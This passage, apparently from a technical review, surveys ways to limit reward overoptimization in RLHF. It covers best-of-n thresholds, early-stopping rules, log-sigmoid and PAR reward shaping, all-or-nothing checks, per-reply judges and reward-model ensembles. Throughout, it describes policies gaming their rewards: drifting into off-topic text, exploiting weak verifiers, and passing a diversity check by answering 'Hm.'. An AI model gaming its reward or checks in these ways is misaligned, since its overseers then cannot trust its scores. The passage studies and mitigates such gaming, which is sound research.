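In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 replies to a single prompt and deliberately made the proxy wrong about the highest-scoring ones. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, the tuned softer rule earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. A second experiment used small learned proxies and a gold reward model, which had scored 12,600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. A developer can get those 12.6 million true-reward labels from a model but not from people. However, HedgeTune needs the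 labels only once, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or an expensive reward model.

The same data could provide a rough proxy point without any training. In the example with the faulty top 5%, quality peaks at n = 5, where the average proxy percentile is 5/6, or 0.83. If the component's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its proxy point along this path is 0.83. Khalaf and colleagues also propose a variant that draws n from a Poisson distribution. For evenly spread scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score, so it closely approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty. But real training doesn't follow the ideal path. Gao and colleagues needed different formulas for best-of-n selection and PPO, so a threshold from sampled replies is a starting estimate that still needs to be confirmed with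 a training run.

A sample also misses flaws in replies too rare to appear in it. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of replies can change the average true reward by at most 3% of its range at n = 32 replies per prompt, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. A developer who samples only 32 could therefore see steady improvement even if performance would decline at larger n. The risk is especially high in reinforcement learning, which can make a once-rare reply common.

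Gui and colleagues examined existing sets of 32 replies per prompt, covering five tasks and a range of learned reward models, and found that such declines were rare and occurred only in programming. They used half of the labelled data to choose a limit on n and the other half to check it. The average true reward of the top-ranked replies and ordinary ranking accuracy were about equally good at predicting where a limit would help.

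A more severe failure occurred when one reward model rated answers to mathematics problems without seeing the questions. The best n fell from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 accuracy was six percentage points below its peak.

For tasks with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough shortcut. If the proxy scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, best-of-n helps at first and then harms when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

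n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.35, the crossover is at about n = 59. This needs only a few hundred labelled answers, but the result is very sensitive to error. With 200 answers of each kind and standard deviations near 1, the difference of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.07. One standard error either way moves the crossover to 17 or 588.

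When a reward has several components, a developer can also use labelled replies to set their weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models at the selection stage and tunes their weights on a small set of gold or checkable samples. The combination improved stably as the number of samples grew, and it beat best-of-n selection with various reward models. Its performance depends heavily on how strongly the models' errors correlate, because two models that make the same errors can't correct each other.

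### Warning signs without labels

Shared blind spots also limit the most common warning sign, disagreement among reward models. A developer can train several models for the same component on different samples of the preference data and compare their scores during the run. Suppose four relevance models score early replies at 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, and later replies at 0.60, 0.71, 0.88 and 0.95. The average rises from 0.705 to 0.785, but the lowest score falls from 0.69 to 0.60. The wider spread suggests that the policy now writes replies unlike those in the training data, so the models are extrapolating. The developer can track the spread separately for each component, which could show which component's influence to limit.

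This assumes that the models make different mistakes. If longer answers won nearly every comparison in the shared data, all four models will reward length, and their scores will agree however long the replies get. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes earlier evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and proposes a pessimistic selection method that needs only one reward model. Disagreement doesn't help with a programmed check, such as the brevity score in the Qwen experiments, because every copy of the check gives the same score.

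Another sign is a rise in the share of replies unlike the proxy's training data. Dai and colleagues' method flags such replies without gold scores, so a developer could track the share for each learned component. Relying on this sign assumes that unfamiliar replies are the ones the reward model misjudges. A policy that learns a better way of answering will also produce unfamiliar replies, so a rising share is a reason to collect some human ratings but does not by itself justify stopping training.

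### Stopping when the gains shrink

Early-stopping theory can offer a guarantee rather than a warning if the developer can say how wrong the proxy might be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible frequencies, and two reward functions have an angle between them.

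Training on the proxy first moves straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually some frequency reaches a limit, such as zero, and training has to turn and follow the boundary. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the same distance brings a smaller gain in proxy reward.

Let φ be the angle between the current movement and the proxy, and θ the largest angle there could be between the proxy and the true reward. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the movement. Once that exceeds 90 degrees, further training could lower true reward. This happens when cos φ < sin θ, and cos φ is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance as a share of the largest possible gain. So the rule is to stop when

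gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

With θ = 30 degrees, training stops when a step gains less than half of what a step straight towards the proxy would. With θ = 10 degrees, it continues until the share drops below 17%. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without early stopping, and in none with it. But stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops once any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, and most of those would have kept improving. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

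If the real angle θ is larger than the developer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a learned reward, so developers still need ground truth, but earlier in the process. The rule also requires the frequencies. For a language model, the states are all possible partial texts, so a developer could only estimate the frequencies from samples. The researchers say this may be expensive and noisy.

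For a composite reward, the angle depends on the weights. Suppose that correctness and brevity are at right angles and have equal lengths, and that true quality is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity. A reward that weights them equally is 39 degrees from true quality, and training on it should stop when its gains fall below 62% of the maximum. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would bring the angle to zero, and training would never need to stop. Brevity alone is 84 degrees away, so the rule would halt a run on brevity almost immediately, even though some brevity is worth having. A developer can therefore use the rule to decide when to end training on a particular sum, but not to find a threshold for each component.

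## Limiting a component without a fitted threshold

A developer who can't find a component's proxy point can still make the component less rewarding as its score rises. Several methods do this with information that is easier to get, such as the scores of typical replies from the starting model, a rule written in advance, a judge's verdict on each reply, or agreement among several reward models.

### Rewards that flatten out

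In a plain sum, a component's tenth point earns as much as its first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead pass each learned reward through a curve that flattens:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Here σ is the sigmoid that also bounds the weights in constrained RLHF, and r_ref is the score of a reference reply to the same prompt. A reply counts as good if a person would prefer it to the reference, which has probability σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model. The formula assumes that training should multiply each reply's starting probability by its chance of being good, and then rescale. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength 1 multiplies the starting probability by exp(u) before rescaling, so u must be the logarithm of that chance.

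The slope of the curve, σ(−(r − r_ref)), is how much the policy gains from one more unit of raw score. The table also includes a plain sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref), which a later study preferred.

| Score relative to the reference | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 below | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 above | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 above | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

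If one reply would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, people would hardly notice the difference between them. But training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second reply relative to the first by about 10, whereas training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01.

Wang and colleagues combine rewards by adding the transformed scores. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the total is the log of the probability that the reply is good on every property, provided that the judgements are independent given the prompt and reply. For example, a reply that would beat the references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same total raw score as one that would do so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. After the transform, the balanced reply scores higher because its probability of being good on both properties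 is 0.81, about 1.8 times the other reply's 0.45.

The transform also limits how much a gain in one component can offset a loss in another. If brevity is already 3 units above its reference, making the reply even shorter can add at most 0.049 to the total. With relevance at its reference, that would offset a loss of only about 0.1 units of relevance. In a raw sum, 3 more units of brevity would offset a loss of 3 units of relevance.

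The method needs a sensible reference but no quality labels. For helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 replies per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that".

They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be both helpful and harmless, and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. A reply won if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often across the KL divergences they plotted, and the gap was largest at high divergence, where the raw sum deteriorated. In separate runs on single rewards, the transform also made the policy less likely to fall back on lists or advice to consult a professional. But this definition of a win is close to the goal built into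 the formula, and the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models used in training.

The choice of reference also affects how much each component counts, as the weights do. A component with a lower reference flattens sooner, leaving more of the incentive with the others. In the PPO runs, the researchers raised the reference for helpfulness to the 75th percentile after finding that the raw sum did best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness. They acknowledge that their choices were probably not optimal. Using log σ(r) without a reference did worse than the raw reward, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change any preferences, but it moves the point where log σ(r) flattens.

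Even with a good reference, the log-sigmoid's slope never reaches zero, so a higher score always increases the reward. An equality constraint such as the one in ξ-PPO can turn a component's weight negative and push the score back down, but with the log-sigmoid, any downward pressure has to come from the KL penalty or from other components. The reference may also be far from the proxy point. If quality starts to fall while the score is still below the reference, the policy keeps at least half of the full incentive to raise the score as it passes peak quality.

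### A later test of bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared the log-sigmoid with seven other remedies on one task. Their own proposal, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the sigmoid without the logarithm:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

PAR averages over ten reference replies per prompt by default, though one worked about as well. Its reward stays between 0 and 1, while the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. The researchers argue that extreme rewards make PPO's value model hard to train, and that its errors then lead to overly large policy updates.

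They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with a single learned reward for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results on two benchmarks. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 and the MT-Bench score out of 10.

| Method | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
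| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| WARM (one reward model made by averaging the weights of five) | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw reward failed badly. Asked for slides on chips in aerospace, one policy trained this way wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". The log-sigmoid avoided most of this, but its win rate still declined during training while the reward model's score rose. Wang and colleagues reported a better result, but they had tried a range of KL penalties. Fu and colleagues used one weak penalty for all methods, which may have been too weak for the log-sigmoid.

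Clipping failed even though a clipped reward is bounded, likely because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores. Lowering a fixed cap on the raw reward, by contrast, reduced the damage.

The researchers then trained with the three best methods for a second pass. WARM and min–max rescaling began to lose quality, while PAR held steady. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run, as the researchers acknowledge. Its main advantage is that it gives a developer more time to stop training before quality falls.

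They also found that the reward model's preference for a reply over the reference matched the judge's verdicts only up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference. PAR's slope there is still 64% of its maximum, so the curve flattens in roughly the right region but not at the point where the score stops being informative. To make the two coincide, the developer would have to measure that point, which would amount to fitting a threshold.

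PAR helped less with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 late in training, while the win rate with PAR also declined but ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward ended slightly higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.81 for PAR. Fu and colleagues point out that GRPO has no value model for PAR to stabilize.

GRPO's standardization may be another reason. Suppose three replies score 3, 4 and 5 above the reference. PAR gives them 0.953, 0.982 and 0.993, which are almost equal, but after standardization their advantages are −1.11, 0.29 and 0.82. The raw scores would give −1, 0 and 1, so standardization undoes nearly all of the flattening. In a composite reward, if the developer adds the component scores before standardizing, the other components can supply most of the spread, which preserves the flattening. Standardizing each component separately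 removes it. These experiments used one reward model at a time, so they don't test this.

### Credit only when every check passes

Another way to remove the incentive is to turn each component into a pass-or-fail check and reward only replies that pass every check. Shortening a reply that is already short enough then doesn't increase its reward.

Kuaishou GameMind Lab describes such a reward in its *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), on small models that play characters in games. After supervised training, the models sometimes wrote overlong replies, broke the formatting rules or copied earlier lines. The lab corrected this with GRPO and the reward

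r = min(r_format, r_length, r_diversity)

Each part is 0 or 1. The format check requires correct markup for actions, and the length check allows 1 to 100 characters of text outside the action descriptions. For the diversity check, a program splits the new reply and the character's earlier replies into sentences and compares every pair. It divides the number of two-character sequences that both sentences contain by the number that appear in at least one of them, and the reply fails if this ratio exceeds 0.4 for any pair.

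The developer doesn't need quality measurements for this, but does need to know acceptable limits in advance. The table gives scores out of 100 for models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, before and after this stage.

| Quality | 8B before | 8B after | 4B before | 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 81.8 | 98.5 | 68.6 | 92.1 |
| Diversity | 85.2 | 94.9 | 85.2 | 93.4 |
| Language quality | 94.7 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 92.6 |
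| Consistency with the character | 86.2 | 86.0 | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| Consistency with earlier dialogue | 82.4 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 67.5 |
| Knowledge of the game's world | 38.1 | 34.3 | 26.7 | 23.8 |

Length and diversity, which the reward checks directly, improved a lot. Scores fell slightly for two qualities it doesn't check, though perhaps only by chance, since repeated evaluations of consistency with earlier dialogue on a smaller set of characters had standard deviations of 4 to 14 points. The before-and-after scores can't show whether a plain sum of the three checks would have done worse.

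A character could pass the checks by answering "Hm." to everything, because the diversity check ignores sentences of fewer than five characters and gives full marks when nothing is left to compare. The language and character scores show no sign that the models did this. The pass mark also doesn't determine the average length of responses. If lengths vary with a standard deviation of 20 characters, a policy averaging 90 breaks the 100-character limit 31% of the time and one averaging 60 breaks it 2% of the time, so training pushes the average well below the limit.

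The main drawback is sparse feedback. The game models could already pass each check much of the time, which is why the method suited them. Suppose a reply passes each of three independent checks with probability 0.7. It passes all three 34% of the time, and a group of eight replies almost always contains both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. With ten such checks, only 2.8% of replies pass them all, and about 80% of groups contain no success. A reply that passes nine checks then gets the same reward as one that passes none. In the Qwen3 experiments with correctness and brevity, the minimum rule failed partly because the models couldn't yet solve the problems briefly.

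Partial credit provides more feedback, but it can reward replies that fail some of the requirements. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for following instructions with several requirements. A reward given only when a reply met every criterion led to an overall score of 58.1, a reward equal to the share of criteria met led to 53.6, and an equal mixture of the two led to 55.7. The all-or-nothing reward had an advantage because it matched the way the benchmark scored replies.

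Shang and colleagues tested the same choice on Qwen3-1.7B with pairs of requirements, such as starting the reply with a verb. They gave either 0.5 for each requirement met or 1 only when both were met, and found that partial credit could impede training. With only two requirements, replies that meet both may not be rare, so the result doesn't show whether partial credit would also impede training with ten.

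*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) attributes both sparse and ambiguous feedback to reducing a whole rubric to one score per reply. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns models that reason about images, gives partial credit for desirable features but cancels it when the verifier confirms a listed error. This lets the policy learn before it can satisfy every criterion, while preventing good features from offsetting a serious mistake, provided that the mistake is on the list.

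### Judging each reply

The same idea works when the main reward is a learned score. At Meta, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on chat, instruction following, mathematics and programming, user engagement, and safety. They sorted prompts by task and gave each task its own set of judges and whichever of three reward models suited it. Some judges are programs that check an answer or run code, and others are language models that look for false claims or needless refusals. In the policy-gradient version, the reward is

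reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_base)), if the reply passes every judge

reward = 0, otherwise

where y_base is a baseline reply to the same prompt. The first line is PAR with a single reference, published earlier under another name. The judges supply what the curve lacks, because a wrong solution gets zero even if the reward model loves it. As in the gating rule that Li and colleagues later proposed for Qwen3, a high score on one property can't compensate for failing the one that matters most.

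The researchers also limit how far each reply may depart from the starting model, by multiplying the reward by

max{1 − log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] / KL_max, 0}

With KL_max set to 10, a reply whose log-probability has risen by 4 keeps 60% of its reward, and one whose log-probability has risen by 10 or more gets no reward. The method doesn't use Lagrange multipliers, which need tuning and can oscillate.

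Xu and colleagues report gains over PPO of 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 12.5% on Arena-Hard and 5% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. PPO's programming scores dropped sharply after a certain number of steps, while the new method's scores kept improving. The method changed several things at once, including the judges, the shape of the reward and the settings for each task, so the comparison with PPO can't show how much the judges contributed.

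Moskovitz and colleagues applied their thresholds to averages rather than to individual replies. A policy can meet an average target of 100 words by writing half its replies in 20 words and half in 180, but a limit of 150 words per reply would reject the longer half. For safety, a developer clearly wants a limit on each reply, since a thousand harmless answers don't make up for one that explains how to build a bomb.

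But some targets make sense only as averages, such as the intent threshold of 0.48 in the GPT-2 experiment. A judge of individual replies could either require every reply to match the transcript or ignore intent, and neither would produce an average of 0.48. A limit on each reply also doesn't control where the component settles within the permitted range, as the "Hm." example shows.

The method depends on knowing how each reward model goes wrong and on having a judge that can detect it. An unforeseen flaw goes undetected, and the reply receives whatever score the reward model gives it. The policy may also exploit a weak judge, such as the GPT-4o-mini verifier that gave medical answers credit for criteria they had only half met. Feedback can also become sparse again, because two of the paper's three training algorithms skip a prompt if no sampled reply passes, though one of them tries the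 baseline reply first. The policy may therefore learn nothing from the prompts it finds hardest.

### Several models for one component

The methods so far accept the reward model's scores and change how much they pay. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, try to make the score itself harder to exploit. They train k reward models for the same target and combine their scores R₁ to R_k in one of three ways:

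mean: (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ

worst case: minᵢ Rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance of the Rᵢ

In the earlier example of four relevance models whose scores drift apart during training, the later replies have a higher mean score than the earlier ones (0.785 against 0.705) but a lower worst-case score (0.60 against 0.69). The uncertainty-weighted score is still higher for the later replies at λ = 0.5, the value the researchers used in their main best-of-n results, and becomes higher for the earlier ones only when λ exceeds about 4.2. A suitable λ therefore depends on the scale of the scores, while the worst-case score has no parameter to tune.

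The worst case and the KuaiRP reward both take a minimum, but the worst case uses it to pick the most pessimistic of several estimates of one property, while the KuaiRP reward uses it to pick the weakest of several different properties.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some experiments flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 replies, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores showed no overoptimization. The mean score led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one model that greatly overrates a reply can still raise the mean. The ensembles reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than single reward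 models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

With PPO, the pessimistic ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered its final score. The developer needs only the existing preference data, but has to train five reward models and run them all on every reply.

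An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share, and the developer still has to set the balance between components. The brevity score in the Qwen3 runs was accurate, so an ensemble would not have stopped the summed reward from rewarding nine-token guesses. Pessimism can even shift the balance by accident. If the relevance models disagree about unusual replies and a program scores brevity, taking the worst case lowers the relevance reward for those replies but not the brevity reward, which gives the policy a stronger incentive to be brief.

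Fu and colleagues' result for WARM is only a partial test of ensembles against bounded rewards. WARM averages the models' weights and gives a single score, so it avoids running five models but can't penalize disagreement among them. A pessimistic ensemble might have lasted longer into the second pass, and a developer could also apply PAR's curve to the ensemble's worst-case score.
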